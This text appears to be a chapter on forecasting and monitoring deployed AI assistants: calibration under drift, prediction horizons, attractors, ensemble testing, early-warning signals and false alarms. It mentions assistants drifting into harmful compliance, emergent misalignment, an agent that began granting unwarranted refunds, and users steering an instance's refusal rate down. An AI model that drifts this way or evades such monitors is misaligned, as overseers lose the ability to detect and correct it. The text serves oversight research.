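When conditions change, ToolChain-CRC gives more weight to past runs that resemble current ones. In one simulated test with worse searches and less reliable tools, faulty runs that were accepted made up 10.4% of all runs when the method scored only final answers. Scoring whole runs reduced this to 0.4%, and adding similarity weights reduced it to 0.3%, so nearly all the gain came from scoring whole runs. However, the full method stopped or referred 85% of runs over the whole test.

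Weighting by similarity reduces the amount of data behind each decision. Opoku and Banahene measure this by the effective sample size, $n_{\text{eff}} = 1/\sum_i w_i^2$, for weights that add up to 1. If 1,000 past runs have equal weight, it is 1,000, but if ten of them share all the weight equally, it is 10. To allow for chance, the method subtracts

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(m/\delta)}{2\,n_{\text{eff}}}}$$

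from the target, where $m$ is the number of thresholds it considers and $\delta$ the accepted chance of error. With 100 thresholds, $\delta = 0.05$ and the paper's target of 8%, the allowance uses up the whole target unless $n_{\text{eff}}$ is above about 600. An instance with an unusual history, which may be the one that most needs a forecast, will rarely have that many close matches.

The guarantee also needs an allowance for drift, and this allowance assumes that runs with similar features have similar failure rates. In a simulated test, Opoku and Banahene estimated a median combined allowance for drift and chance of 0.675 after conditions changed, although only 0.3% of runs were both accepted and faulty. A bound that loose guarantees almost nothing, and they recommend treating a large allowance as a warning that the calibration data no longer fit. The system should then refer more cases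 to people while the provider collects new runs.

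## How far ahead behaviour can be predicted

Recalibration widens a forecaster's intervals until they cover enough outcomes. At some horizon the intervals become so wide that the forecast is no more informative than the base rate. That horizon is shorter because the system's outputs are random, nobody knows its future inputs, and small differences in its state may grow.

Averaging over many answers reduces the effect of random outputs on a trait such as a refusal rate. Randomness matters more when an output becomes part of the system's state. If one copy of the shop's assistant saves a note about a rude customer and another copy doesn't, the two may behave differently for months. Unknown inputs are a separate problem that studying the assistant more closely won't solve. In the online-shop example, the risk of crossing the line is about 6% while nobody knows whether an audit is coming, and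 either 40% or 2% once somebody knows. Behaviour would still be sensitive to small differences even if a tester fixed every input and removed all the randomness.

Testers can measure each source of uncertainty by running copies of an instance and varying one thing at a time. They change only the random seeds, then only the simulated customers, then only a detail in the saved notes, and compare how much the copies' behaviour varies each time. The three amounts need not add up to the variation seen when all three change at once, since an unusual customer may matter only if a particular note exists. But if most of the variation comes from the customers, learning more about the workload will improve the forecast more than recording the instance's state more fully.

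### Errors that grow by a constant factor

In a chaotic system, small differences grow on average by the same factor at every step, as a debt does under compound interest. If two states start a distance $\delta_0$ apart, then after $t$ steps the distance is roughly

$$\delta_t \approx \delta_0 e^{\lambda t},$$

until it is as large as the system allows. The growth rate $\lambda$ is the Lyapunov exponent. A negative exponent means that differences shrink. In the earlier example where each update multiplied an existing error by 1.05, $\lambda$ is $\ln 1.05$, or about 0.05 per update.

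Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, a review of about 200 papers, gives a version for a finite number of steps $K$:

$$\lambda_K = \frac{1}{K}\ln \sigma_{\max}\left(J_{K-1}\cdots J_1 J_0\right).$$

$J_i$ is the matrix of derivatives at step $i$, and $\sigma_{\max}$ is the largest factor by which the $K$ steps together can stretch a tiny difference.

A forecast is useful for as long as its error stays below some tolerance $\Delta$. Setting $\delta_0 e^{\lambda h} = \Delta$ and solving for $h$ gives the horizon,

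$$h = \frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\frac{\Delta}{\delta_0}.$$

Suppose a team knows its assistant's harmful-compliance rate to within 0.01 and can tolerate an error of 0.2. If the error grows exponentially at a rate of 0.1 per session, the prediction horizon is $\ln 20 / 0.1$, or about 30 sessions. Measuring the initial rate ten times more precisely adds only $\ln 10 / 0.1$, or about 23 sessions.

| Initial error | $\lambda = 0.05$ | $\lambda = 0.1$ | $\lambda = 0.2$ |
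|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 60 sessions | 30 | 15 |
| 0.001 | 106 | 53 | 26 |
| 0.0001 | 152 | 76 | 38 |

Gaining those extra sessions takes much more testing. At a true rate of 5%, a standard error of 0.01 takes about 475 test prompts and a standard error of 0.001 takes 47,500, but this hundredfold increase less than doubles the horizon. Halving the exponent would double the horizon, which is a reason to design update rules for stability.

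The formula holds only if the error grows exponentially. If each session instead added a new independent error of 0.01 and old errors stayed the same size, the total error would grow with the square root of the number of sessions and take 400 sessions to reach 0.2. A measured horizon therefore depends on the shape of the growth as well as its speed.

### Attractors and their basins

Trajectories can also converge. The region where they settle is called an attractor, and the starting states that lead to it form its basin. Pacchiardi and colleagues give the example of a Hopfield network, a simple neural network that stores several patterns and settles into one of them depending on its starting state. Someone who runs it many times from starting points in one basin learns nothing about the other patterns.

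Suppose an assistant's rate of refusing dangerous requests affects the user feedback it learns from. If the rate is above 70%, users who want firm answers stay and praise the refusals, and the rate climbs to 95%. If it is below 70%, users who dislike refusals dominate the feedback, and the rate falls to 40%. Two instances that start at 71% and 69% therefore end up 55 points apart, even though the system isn't chaotic and almost all other pairs with similar starting rates converge.

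A tester might run 300 trials of this assistant, all starting from the released version's rate of 90%, and find that every one ends at 95%. The rule of three then gives an upper bound on the risk for similar users and starting states, but the trials have sampled only one basin of attraction. One determined user could push an instance below 70%, after which ordinary feedback would lower its rate to 40% and keep it there even after that user left. Pacchiardi and colleagues warn of this kind of persistence after an attack.

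The border between basins can also be complicated. Farid describes a ship rolling in waves. As the waves get higher, fractal fingers extend into the set of starting positions from which the ship stays upright, so capsizing becomes hard to predict well before the upright state becomes unstable. Chaos and multiple attractors can occur separately or together. Pacchiardi and colleagues cite Lorenz's weather model for chaos alone, the Hopfield network for multiple attractors alone, and Chua's electrical circuit for both.

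### One example against a claim about all states

A tester needs very little data to demonstrate either problem. Two nearly identical instances that separate under identical inputs show sensitivity, and one trajectory that settles somewhere new shows another attractor. Ruling out either problem requires covering every state the system could reach. To exclude chaos, for example, the tester has to show that $\lambda(z) \le 0$ for every such state $z$, including those that no trial has visited.

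A single diverging pair shows that a forecast can fail at that point. To show chaos, the tester also has to find that small differences keep growing along the trajectory. Pacchiardi and colleagues' claim that one diverging pair demonstrates chaos is therefore slightly too strong. The pair at 71% and 69% also diverges, because the two values are on opposite sides of a border.

Proof is possible in special cases. Jones (2026), in *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback*, studied a loop in which a language model reads a fixed prompt followed by one input vector, and its output becomes the next input. The output is a probability-weighted blend of all possible next words instead of one chosen word. For the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 transformer, Jones used interval arithmetic, which keeps strict bounds on rounding errors, to prove that at one setting the loop has two attractors,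 a cycle of two steps and a cycle of three. The proof covers only selected cycles and their surroundings, so there is still no complete list of where the loop can end up.

### Where debates between models end up

In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) looked for attractors in ordinary text. They had language models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns, first against copies of themselves and then against each other. They converted each reply into a vector representing its meaning, subtracted the topic's average, and compared where the debates ended.

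Their separation score for a model takes the mean squared distance from its endpoints to those of the nearest other model and divides it by the mean squared distance of its own endpoints from their centre. The eight scores run from 1.50 for Nemotron to 4.08 for Gemini Flash. Ko and Geiping treat any score above 1 as a sign that a model has its own region. But if $W_A$ and $W_B$ are the spreads of the two sets of endpoints and $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$ their centres, the score equals

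$$S_A = 1 + \frac{W_B + \lVert \mu_A - \mu_B\rVert^2}{W_A},$$

which can't be below 1. Two models whose endpoints had exactly the same distribution would score about 2, and four of the eight models score less than that. A low score doesn't prove overlap either, because two clusters can be far apart in a few dimensions and widely spread in the other 380. The scores therefore say little about whether the regions are separate, and nothing about whether debates converge over time.

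Better evidence comes from plots of the debates, which start in a shared region and separate by model as the turns go by. To check whether the assigned roles of supporter and opponent caused this, Ko and Geiping replaced both with a neutral "discussant", and the models still separated. They also repeated selected debates with three random seeds, and the repeats ended in comparable regions. So the endpoints are reproducible and don't come only from role-play. Neither check shows that debates with very different beginnings converge on the same region, or that they would still be there at turn 100.

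Ko and Geiping also cite a case from Anthropic in which two copies of Claude Opus 4 talked freely. Over 90% of the conversations moved through philosophy and mutual gratitude to an exchange of symbols with hardly any words. This ending would be hard to guess from the opening turns, but someone who had seen a few such conversations could forecast with some confidence how the next would end.

The endpoint also depends on the partner. When two different models debated each other, the final distance between them was on average 24% smaller than the distance between the endpoints they reached when each debated itself. It was 68% smaller for GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano, and slightly larger for Grok 4.1 and Gemini Flash. Claude Haiku moved about 27% of the way towards its partners' usual endpoints, while GPT-4.1 nano moved 67%. If people influence models in the same way, the usual endpoint depends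 on both the user and the assistant, and a forecaster can't determine it from the assistant alone.

The opinions LLM agents start with can be a poor guide to where their discussion ends. *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (2026) estimates a hidden "anchor" for each agent from how its opinions move. In some model families, the anchor matches the agent's first opinion and the group stays within the range of first opinions. In others, the anchor lies elsewhere and the group can move outside that range. A forecaster would have to estimate the anchor from opinions recorded during a discussion.

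Randomness can move a system out of an attractor. Farid studied loops in which GPT-2 repeats the same phrase. The repeated word's lead over the most likely alternative grows during the first few repetitions and then levels off. Because the lead stays finite, random sampling eventually breaks every loop, but it may take a very long time. At a sampling temperature of 0.31 (low randomness), the median probability that a loop lasted to the end of a 320-token run was 89%, and at 0.75 it was 6%. A behaviour that lasts throughout a 20-session forecast can therefore still end within a year.

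### Small differences in reasoning

In the clearest study of sensitivity to small changes in the prompt, *Chaos in reason*, Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026) removed all randomness from a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 by having it always choose its most likely next token. They then made changes to the prompt's numerical representation that were far smaller than changing a word, and compared the resulting chains of reasoning.

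About 90% of pairs of runs followed the same pattern. At first both runs chose identical tokens, and the difference between their internal states had no visible effect or even shrank. Then one token differed, and because every later token depended on it, the runs rapidly separated. Exponential curves fitted these jumps badly, so the researchers found no reliable overall Lyapunov exponent. They instead measured the number of tokens before the first difference.

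This pattern changes how much extra precision helps. Suppose the hidden difference stays at a constant size $\delta$ and flips each token with a probability proportional to $\delta$. The average wait for the first flip is proportional to $1/\delta$, so making the difference ten times smaller would keep the runs' tokens identical for ten times as long on average. Under the exponential formula, it would add only a fixed number of steps. After the first flip, the size of $\delta$ no longer matters. This simple model of their result is untested, but it shows how far off the exponential formula could be.

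A model's output flips from one token to another where the two are almost tied. Shimao and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *Low-Margin Branch Points in Deterministic LLM Deliberation*, disturbed the internal state of a 7-billion-parameter model while five copies of it discussed health policy. The text changed within ten tokens after 11.8% of 5,120 disturbances at near-ties, and after none of 2,560 at points where one token was clearly favoured. Some disturbances were as large as the state itself, and excluding the two largest sizes lowers the near-tie figure to 3.7%.

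A forecaster needs to know whether different text leads to different behaviour. Shimao and Khern-am-nuai followed 15 of the changed discussions to the end. The wording stayed different in all 15, the agents' preferences or decision changed in four, and the final decision changed in three. They chose these cases because the text had already changed, so three in 15 isn't a general rate. The other 12 show that a lasting difference in wording can leave the final decision unchanged. A behavioural profile depends even less on exact wording because it averages over hundreds of answers, so two instances could produce completely different sentences for months and have the same refusal rate.

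Memory seems to determine how long a small difference survives. When Jaca and colleagues limited the model's context window to a moderate number of tokens, the two runs often never diverged, because the altered prompt left the window before it had changed the output. With a long window, the prompt remained in context and the runs eventually diverged. An assistant with stored notes keeps old differences available for much longer than any context window, which might make it more sensitive to them. This is a guess, since neither Jaca and colleagues nor Ko and Geiping tested long-term memory or weight updates.

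### Which exponents researchers have measured

Shimao, Khern-am-nuai and Kim (2026), in *Collective AI can amplify tiny perturbations into divergent decisions*, come closest to measuring an exponent for behaviour. Their committees of five agents debated policy for 20 rounds and recorded preferences over three options in each round. In one set of experiments, rerunning the same text gave identical results, so any divergence had to come from differences in the starting text. Committees given 20 versions of the same scenario, differing only in phrasing or formatting, drifted apart and often reached different decisions.

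In a second set of experiments, the committees used commercial models, and the researchers repeated identical runs at temperature 0, which is supposed to remove most randomness. They fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the distance between runs over rounds 3 to 20. For one health scenario, the slope ranged from 0.022 per round, when all agents used the same model and had no roles, to 0.095, when they used different models. If these slopes are treated as Lyapunov exponents, ten times more precision would extend how far ahead behaviour can be predicted by between 24 and 104 rounds.

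But a positive slope on a logarithmic scale doesn't establish exponential growth. If the distance grew with the square root of the number of rounds, as it does when independent noise accumulates, the same fit would give a slope of 0.051. Linear growth from zero would give 0.102. The four slopes for this scenario are 0.022, 0.052, 0.054 and 0.095, so all of them could arise without exponential growth. Shimao and colleagues describe the slopes as working measures of instability and don't claim to have proved chaos. The experiments are good evidence that small differences persist and grow over 20 rounds, but weak evidence about what would happen over 200.

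Jones measured positive exponents only in the loop that feeds back a blend of words, in models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. In one detailed map of temperature and steering strength, 30% of settings were chaotic, and these lay next to settings where the loop repeated a fixed text. A small change in settings could therefore make a predictable system unpredictable.

The same work shows that an exact copy of a state doesn't always reproduce its trajectory. Jones reran loops in the smallest model and changed only how the computer grouped requests into batches, which alters rounding. The text changed in 173 of 192 chaotic loops and in 7 of 192 periodic ones. A provider can copy an AI system's state much more exactly than a meteorologist can measure the atmosphere, but in a chaotic regime that advantage eventually disappears.

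Jones stresses that ordinary generation, in which the model chooses one token at a time and the context grows, is a different system. Farid lists the exponent for ordinary generation as an open problem. None of these studies measures how quickly the profiles of two nearly identical instances separate per session, which is the rate used in the horizon formula.

The closest evidence on weight updates comes from ordinary training. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) copied a network partway through training, altered one copy slightly and trained both on the same data in the same order. Early in training, changing a single weight could lead the copies to different solutions. Pre-trained networks were orders of magnitude more stable, though in some cases more pre-training made language models less stable again. The distance between copies did not grow exponentially,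 so the horizon formula would not have described these experiments. The experiments also used fixed datasets, whereas a deployed system influences part of its future training data through its effect on users. That feedback could amplify differences that fixed data would not.

### Weather and climate

One reading of this evidence is fairly hopeful. If trajectories end in a few attractors, a forecaster can predict where an instance will finish without predicting how it gets there. A large group of instances may also be predictable even if single instances are not, just as climatologists can describe a typical July decades ahead but can't forecast the weather on a particular day that far ahead.

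Suppose 30% of instances eventually settle into a careless style and no measurement today reveals which. The best forecast for any one instance is a 30% chance of becoming careless. Among 10,000 independent instances, the number of careless ones will nearly always be within 100 of 3,000. A provider could use the forecast of the total to plan how many reviewers to hire, but it wouldn't know which customers to warn.

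In *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, Baumann and Starnini (2026) show that group forecasts of this kind can work. They simulated 1,000 agents that decide whether to share a political post after seeing how many of their contacts have shared it. They first measured a single agent's response, asking it 200 times for each combination of number of contacts and number who had shared. They then used a formula for spreading on networks to predict what fraction of the group would end up sharing the post. The predictions closely matched the full simulations, though the predicted spread was slightly early for two of the four posts. The method also predicted the tipping points, the number of initial sharers at which a post suddenly reaches most of the group.

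The forecasts were accurate only when the measurement included the right variables. Forecasts based only on the proportion of contacts who had shared a post were wrong, because an agent with 2 sharers among 10 contacts almost never shared it, while one with 20 among 100 did so between 20% and 94% of the time, depending on the post. Group behaviour can also be sensitive to small differences. On a sparse network, a post about gun rights reached 73% of agents from an initial 1.6%, so a small error near that threshold would have made the forecast wrong. These agents also had no memory, so their responses stayed as first measured, whereas a learning system's responses would change as it was used.

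Climate forecasts require stable long-run statistics. Pacchiardi and colleagues note that randomness can bring a system to a state where those statistics no longer depend on where it started, but this gives no information about behaviour at a particular horizon. A product with new users, new tools and regular weight updates may never reach such a state. Instances that share updates also aren't independent, so the true number of careless ones could be far outside the range of 2,900 to 3,100.

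Pacchiardi and colleagues argue that general-purpose learning systems could be chaotic in ways that matter, because their mechanisms for reading context, managing memory and updating weights are all strongly nonlinear. There is no evidence yet that these systems avoid such chaos. Pacchiardi and colleagues add that feedback from users might damp it or make it worse.

So far there is strong evidence that wording is sensitive, but little evidence that profiles are. Hardly anyone has looked for sensitivity in profiles, so the lack of evidence doesn't show that the prediction horizon is long. The horizon has to be measured for each product, and probably again after each major change to how the product learns.

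### Reading the horizon from an ensemble

Weather services handle sensitivity to initial conditions by running a forecast many times from slightly different starting points, and the same method suits learning systems. Shimao and colleagues did something close to this with their 20 rewordings, but they varied the task description instead of an agent's accumulated state.

A tester copies an instance 20 times and makes a small change to each copy, such as rephrasing a note, reordering the notes or dropping an unimportant one. The changes should be about as large as the tester's uncertainty about the instance's state. Each copy then works through simulated sessions with its own random seed and its own plausible customers. Every five sessions, the tester measures the profile on disposable copies and calculates the spread.

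Some of that spread is measurement error, which for 200 prompts and a rate near 5% is the 1.5 percentage points given earlier. If the measured rates have a standard deviation of 2.5 points, the real spread is about $\sqrt{2.5^2 - 1.5^2} = 2$ points. The horizon is the point at which the real spread exceeds the tolerance. A second limit is the point at which the copies differ from each other as much as unrelated instances do. By then, a prediction based on the instance's present state is no better than one based on the base rate.

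The shape of the curve also helps identify why the copies diverge. If the spread keeps doubling over equal numbers of sessions, differences are compounding, and the slope of the spread's logarithm gives $\lambda$. If the spread doubles each time the number of sessions quadruples, independent noise is the more likely cause, and measuring the starting state more accurately won't help much. The committee experiments show that telling these two patterns apart requires a long run. If the copies split into two tight groups, they have probably entered different basins, and the forecast should give a probability for each group instead of an average that describes neither.

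Twenty copies estimate the spread with a standard error of about 16% if the values are roughly normal. They are much worse at detecting rare outcomes. If 5% of possible futures are bad, there is a 36% chance that none of the 20 copies reaches one. Running each copy for 30 sessions, with a 200-prompt test every five sessions, takes 600 sessions and 24,000 test prompts in total. A provider could do this for a sample of instances or for a few important ones, but not for every instance.

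An ensemble also leaves out any error that all its copies share. If the simulated customers are too polite, every copy will meet polite customers and the spread will be too small. The spread of the five simulations in the air-pressure example was also too small. Comparing ensembles with what real instances later did can reveal this problem. If the real instance is like one more member of the ensemble, its measured value should fall outside the range of all 20 copies about 2 times in 21. If that happens far more often, the true horizon is shorter than the ensemble suggests.

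## Early warnings and when to raise them

A provider may worry about an instance for two reasons, and Pacchiardi and colleagues want forecasters to warn about both. A *risk warning* means the forecast probability of a bad profile is high, while a *predictability warning* means the forecast itself is becoming unreliable.

In the online-shop example, an assistant that is about to get a security audit has a 40% chance of crossing the line. The forecast is sound, and the risk is high enough to call for a warning. Another shop's assistant might have a forecast of only 2%, but its owner has just connected it to three tools that no trial included. The forecaster has no data on such assistants, so the 2% is little evidence that the risk is low. A provider that watches only the forecast risk would not raise a warning about this assistant.

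### Signs that an instance is becoming unpredictable

One early warning is that slightly altered copies of the instance spread apart faster than copies of similar instances did in trials. Twenty copies are enough to estimate the spread to within about 16%, so a doubling would stand out but a 20% increase would not.

Forecast errors may also grow. To check this, the provider divides each error by the standard deviation that the forecast implied, squares the result and averages over recent forecasts. The average should be close to 1. If the forecasts are right, the average over ten independent forecasts exceeds 1.8 only about 5% of the time. Errors in long-range forecasts take longer to observe, so it is better to monitor forecasts one session ahead, even if the provider mainly cares about the next 20 sessions.

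The earliest sign may be that an instance's state is unlike any in the trials, because the provider can detect this without waiting for an outcome. The provider could compare the notes, tools and mix of tasks with those in recorded trajectories and count the close matches. Most unfamiliar states are harmless, though. For example, a shop that starts selling abroad would produce one without changing how safe its assistant is. A user who deliberately steers the assistant may also produce an unusual sequence of inputs.

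### Slowing down before a change

Ecologists and climate scientists use another warning sign, *critical slowing down*, in which a system takes longer and longer to recover from small disturbances. *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* (2026) cites papers from 2008 and 2009 by Dakos, Lenton, Scheffer and their colleagues among those that established the idea.

Let $x_t$ be the distance of some trait from its usual level after session $t$. A simple model is

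$$x_{t+1} = \phi\,x_t + \varepsilon_t,$$

where $\varepsilon_t$ is fresh noise with variance 1. (Forecast errors that carry over from one update to the next follow the same equation.) After a disturbance, a share $\phi$ of it remains one session later, $\phi^2$ after two sessions, and so on. If $V$ is the long-run variance of $x$, taking the variance of both sides gives $V = \phi^2 V + 1$, and therefore

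$$V = \frac{1}{1-\phi^2}.$$

The correlation between neighbouring sessions is $\phi$ itself. As $\phi$ approaches 1, recovery slows, and both the variance and the correlation rise.

| $\phi$ | Sessions to recover halfway | Variance | Left of a 10-point disturbance after 5 sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.3 | 0.3 points |
| 0.9 | 6.6 | 5.3 | 5.9 points |
| 0.95 | 13.5 | 10.3 | 7.7 points |

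At $\phi = 1$ the system no longer recovers. An assistant that usually corrects its lapses when users complain might approach that point if its memory gradually fills with notes excusing those lapses.

Measurement error can hide the signal. Suppose the noise in each session has a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points, and the provider measures the trait with 200 prompts, which adds measurement error with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. As $\phi$ goes from 0.5 to 0.9, the true variance almost quadruples, from 0.33 to 1.32. The measured variance includes another 2.25 from the test, so it rises only from 2.6 to 3.6, or by 38%. With 50 measurements before and 50 after, that increase is within sampling error. The measured correlation between sessions rises from 0.06 to 0.33, which is easier to detect but still far below the true value of 0.9.

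A provider can do better by copying the system, disturbing the copies and watching them recover, which ecologists can seldom do with a lake. Suppose 20 copies of the assistant each spend a session with a customer who argues against every refusal, and this raises harmful compliance by 10 points. The copies then go back to ordinary work. According to the table, 0.3 points of the rise would remain after five sessions if $\phi$ is 0.5, and 5.9 points if it is 0.9. With 200 prompts per copy, the average has a standard error of about half a point, so the test would easily distinguish these two values of $\phi$. No published study seems to have tried this on an assistant with memory.

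### False signs and selected cases

Variance and correlation can rise for other reasons. *Tipping points in complex ecological systems* (2026) explains that both can increase in a system with no tipping point if the noise is correlated over time and its character changes. A user who moves from short tasks to month-long projects could have this effect on an assistant. *Prospects for acoustically monitoring ecosystem tipping points* (2025) adds that a single shock, such as a once-in-a-century drought, can raise the variance, and that variance can fall before a tipping point if outside noise decreases. It recommends checking that variance and correlation rise together. This helps rule out false alarms from a single shock, but not from the switch to month-long projects, which could raise both.

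The signs can also appear too late. *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* shows that in systems with many interacting variables, they may emerge only very close to the tipping point. A monitored trait also gives a signal only if it strongly reflects the direction in which the system is losing stability. For example, a provider that tracks refusals could see nothing unusual while the assistant's honesty is about to change.

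A more basic criticism is that researchers choose cases they already know ended in collapse. Suppose they look back at 50 lakes that collapsed and find that variance rose before 40 of the collapses, or 80%. To judge how well rising variance predicts collapse, they also need to know how often it occurs in lakes that don't collapse. If it occurs in 40% of those lakes, and one lake in 100 collapses, only about 2% of the lakes with rising variance will collapse.

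Studying only the periods just before collapses can even create warning signs in a system that had none. Suppose $\phi$ stays at 0.9 and the system collapses whenever chance carries $x$ past some limit. Over most of the system's history $x$ wanders in both directions, but the period just before a collapse has to contain a run of moves towards the limit. That run raises the variance and correlation within the period, although recovery hasn't slowed. The signals have also disappointed some ecologists working with field data. According to the title of one study cited in *Detecting and forecasting tipping points from sample variance alone* (2026), they "have limited applicability to empirical lake data".

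### Changes that give no such sign

*Tipping Points and Cascading Transitions* (2025) distinguishes tipping caused by a loss of stability from tipping caused by noise or by conditions that change too fast. Slowing recovery is a sign of the first kind. If a single event causes the change, recovery can look normal until the event happens. The customer-service agent that began granting refunds after one rewarded request may be an example.

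The same is true of a jump between two states that both remain stable. In the invented case where an assistant settles at a refusal rate of either 95% or 40%, with a border at 70%, $\phi$ could stay at 0.5 at the upper level until the day a user pushes the rate below the border. Small test disturbances would not reveal the border. With larger ones, copies pushed down by 10 or 20 points would recover and copies pushed down by 30 would not, so the provider would know roughly how far away the border is. It would still have to estimate how often users push that hard.

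However, even a large jump can be preceded by a warning, because the warning depends on whether the present state is losing stability. At most tipping points in the ecological literature, the present state loses stability gradually, so the system recovers more and more slowly from disturbances before it moves abruptly to a distant state.

Truong and Truong (2025), in *Entropy Collapse*, overlook this when they argue that systems which reinforce their own outputs collapse without warning. In their model, feedback of strength $\alpha$ concentrates a system's outputs on a few options, while a share $\beta$ of fresh variety spreads them out again. They derive that small departures from the diverse state are multiplied by $(1-\beta)\alpha$ at each step, and that collapse begins when this factor reaches 1. This factor is $\phi$, so their own derivation implies that recovery slows as the threshold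 approaches, which contradicts their claim that correlation times stay finite. Their conclusion that the collapse is abrupt and hard to reverse doesn't depend on this mistake.

### Tests in neural networks

Researchers have looked for early signs mainly in *grokking*, where a network fits its training data early but starts to answer new questions correctly only much later. Accuracy doesn't indicate when this will happen, so grokking is a convenient way to test other signals.

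Several studies report long lead times. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026) describes a measure of curvature that rose 600 to 1,600 training steps before grokking. In *Dimensional Criticality at Grokking Across MLPs and Transformers* (2026), a measure based on gradients distinguished the runs that would grok from those that wouldn't, 100 to 200 passes through the data in advance. The forecaster in *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) predicted when grokking would occur to within 20% in all ten runs, an average of 12,370 steps in advance. All ten runs grokked, so they can't be used to estimate the rate of false alarms. The models had one layer and learned small algebra tasks, and the critical value of the signal differed between tasks.

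Hennick and Corlouer, in *From Density Matrices to Phase Transitions in Deep Learning*, use a more general signal. They track a network's errors on a fixed set of examples over a sliding window of training steps. Normally the errors fluctuate fairly independently. When the network begins to learn something that affects many examples at once, the errors on those examples start to move together, and one pattern dominates the rest. Hennick and Corlouer prove that this signal precedes transitions in which a state gradually loses stability, and they test it in four settings, including *emergent misalignment*, the broad misbehaviour that narrow training can cause.

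The method takes little compute, since it only requires running the network on the chosen examples, but it can't detect a change that affects none of them. A post about the work, *early warning signals for capabilities during training*, acknowledges that nearly all the tests used transitions whose location was already known, so the results are open to the objection about collapsed lakes. One reader asked whether a skill that the model learns gradually would produce the same signal. If it would, many alarms would not indicate a sudden change.

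Emergent misalignment is the closest of these settings to a deployed system that updates its weights. *Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems* (2026) summarises a study by Arnold and Lörch in which the gradient norm, roughly the size of the correction implied by the training data, peaked well before the model's behaviour changed. A provider that updates weights centrally could record this number with almost no extra work, but it would still need to know how often the number peaks before harmless updates.

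Wang, Ying and Kanamori measured false alarms in *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions* (2026). They recorded the probabilities that a small transformer gave to the correct answers on 100 fixed examples, fitted a simple linear rule to each short stretch of training, and measured how badly the rule reproduced that stretch. A large error means the network has stopped changing in a regular way, so this measure is a version of the rising-error sign. They tested several alarm rules on 5 runs that grokked late and 12 that never did.

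| Alarm when the error exceeds | Detected in time | False alarms | Median lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times its baseline | 5 of 5 | 11 of 12 | 1,774 steps |
| 10 times, in two stretches running | 4 of 5 | 6 of 12 | 1,068 steps |
| 20 times its baseline | 2 of 5 | 3 of 12 | Not reported |

If Wang and colleagues had tested only the five runs that grokked, the first rule would have looked perfect. They also report an AUROC of 0.93, which seems to conflict with the table, because a single score that catches only 2 of 5 runs at a 25% false-alarm rate cannot have an AUROC above 0.85. They probably calculated the 0.93 without regard to timing, counting alarms that came after the change as correct.

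The rule was also fragile. On a second set of runs, the two-in-a-row version detected none of the transitions. Because there were so few runs, the median lead of 1,068 steps has a wide 95% range, from 142 to 2,426 steps.

An experiment by Wang and colleagues also supports the idea of disturbing a copy. When they added the same amount of random noise to a network's weights, the network moved about three times as far off course in high-error stretches as in low-error ones. That comparison used only four runs of one kind and five of the other.

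All these systems are networks in training, most of them tiny, and the researchers could inspect them as often as they liked. We do not know whether similar signs precede changes in an assistant that learns through stored notes.

### How many alarms are real

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms when the event is rare. Suppose a provider monitors 10,000 instances and 1% of them are starting to behave badly. Its detector catches 80% of these and raises a false alarm on 5% of the others. The detector raises 80 true alarms and 495 false ones, so only about 14% of the alarms are real.

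Each alarm multiplies the odds that an instance is going bad by the detection rate divided by the false-alarm rate, here 0.80/0.05 = 16. At a base rate of 1%, the odds rise from 1:99 to 16:99. The two-in-a-row rule for grokking has a ratio of only 0.80/0.50 = 1.6, so at the same base rate fewer than 2% of its alarms would be real.

Tests with equal numbers of good and bad cases hide how many alarms would be false when bad cases are rare. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) measures how well people and models can predict from a plan's opening steps whether it will end in something unethical. Its 1,000 plans were written by a language model in matched pairs, and each stops before the first openly unethical step. The score is F1, which combines the share of bad plans caught with the share of alarms that are correct. People scored 0.907 and one open-weight model, Gemma 3 27B, scored 0.839. Specialised safety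 filters, which developers train to recognise explicit harm, scored at most 0.261. Calling every plan unethical would score 0.667, so the useful range of scores is narrow. If people's errors are split evenly between missed plans and false alarms, they raise a false alarm on about 9% of the good plans. At the same error rates, if one plan in 100 were bad, only about 9% of their alarms would be correct.

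A second check that uses more test prompts per instance can greatly increase the share of alarms that are real. Suppose the provider runs an ensemble of 20 copies for each of the 575 flagged instances, and this check confirms 90% of the real cases and 5% of the false ones. That leaves 72 true alarms and about 25 false ones, so 74% are real. At 24,000 test prompts per ensemble, as before, the second check takes 13.8 million prompts, compared with 240 million for running it on every instance. It misses 8 real cases, in addition to the 20 that the first check missed.

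This calculation assumes that the two checks make their mistakes independently. If the ensemble uses the same simulated customers that produced the forecaster's training data, it may repeat the forecaster's errors. If it confirmed half of the false alarms instead of 5%, only 23% of the remaining alarms would be real. The provider can test whether the mistakes are independent by running the second check on a random sample of instances, including some that the first check cleared.

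Repeated checks raise the chance of a false alarm. If a healthy instance has a 5% chance of a false alarm each week and the weeks are independent, it has a 64% chance of at least one in 20 weeks. Keeping the 20-week chance at 5% requires a weekly chance of about 0.26%. In practice, errors tend to persist from week to week, so the chance of at least one false alarm would grow more slowly, but the same healthy instances would set off the alarm repeatedly.

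If an alarm comes from a calibrated forecast, the provider can calculate the share of real alarms in advance, because it equals the average forecast among the flagged instances. Flagging every shop assistant with a risk above 10% selects the hundred with an audit, and 40% of them will cross the line. The provider can't do this calculation for predictability warnings, which mean that the stated probabilities may be wrong. Whether 14% or 40% is good enough depends on how burdensome the response is.

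### Lead time against false alarms

A lower threshold gives earlier warnings and more false ones. Suppose an instance's harmful compliance rises by half a percentage point per session, from 5% to a limit of 15%, which it reaches in session 20. A stable instance stays at 5%. The provider measures both with a standard error of 1.5 points and raises an alarm when a measurement exceeds the threshold.

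| Threshold | Approximate lead time | False alarms per round among 9,900 stable instances |
|---|---|---|
| 6.5% | 17 sessions | 1,571 |
| 8% | 14 sessions | 225 |
| 9.5% | 11 sessions | 13 |

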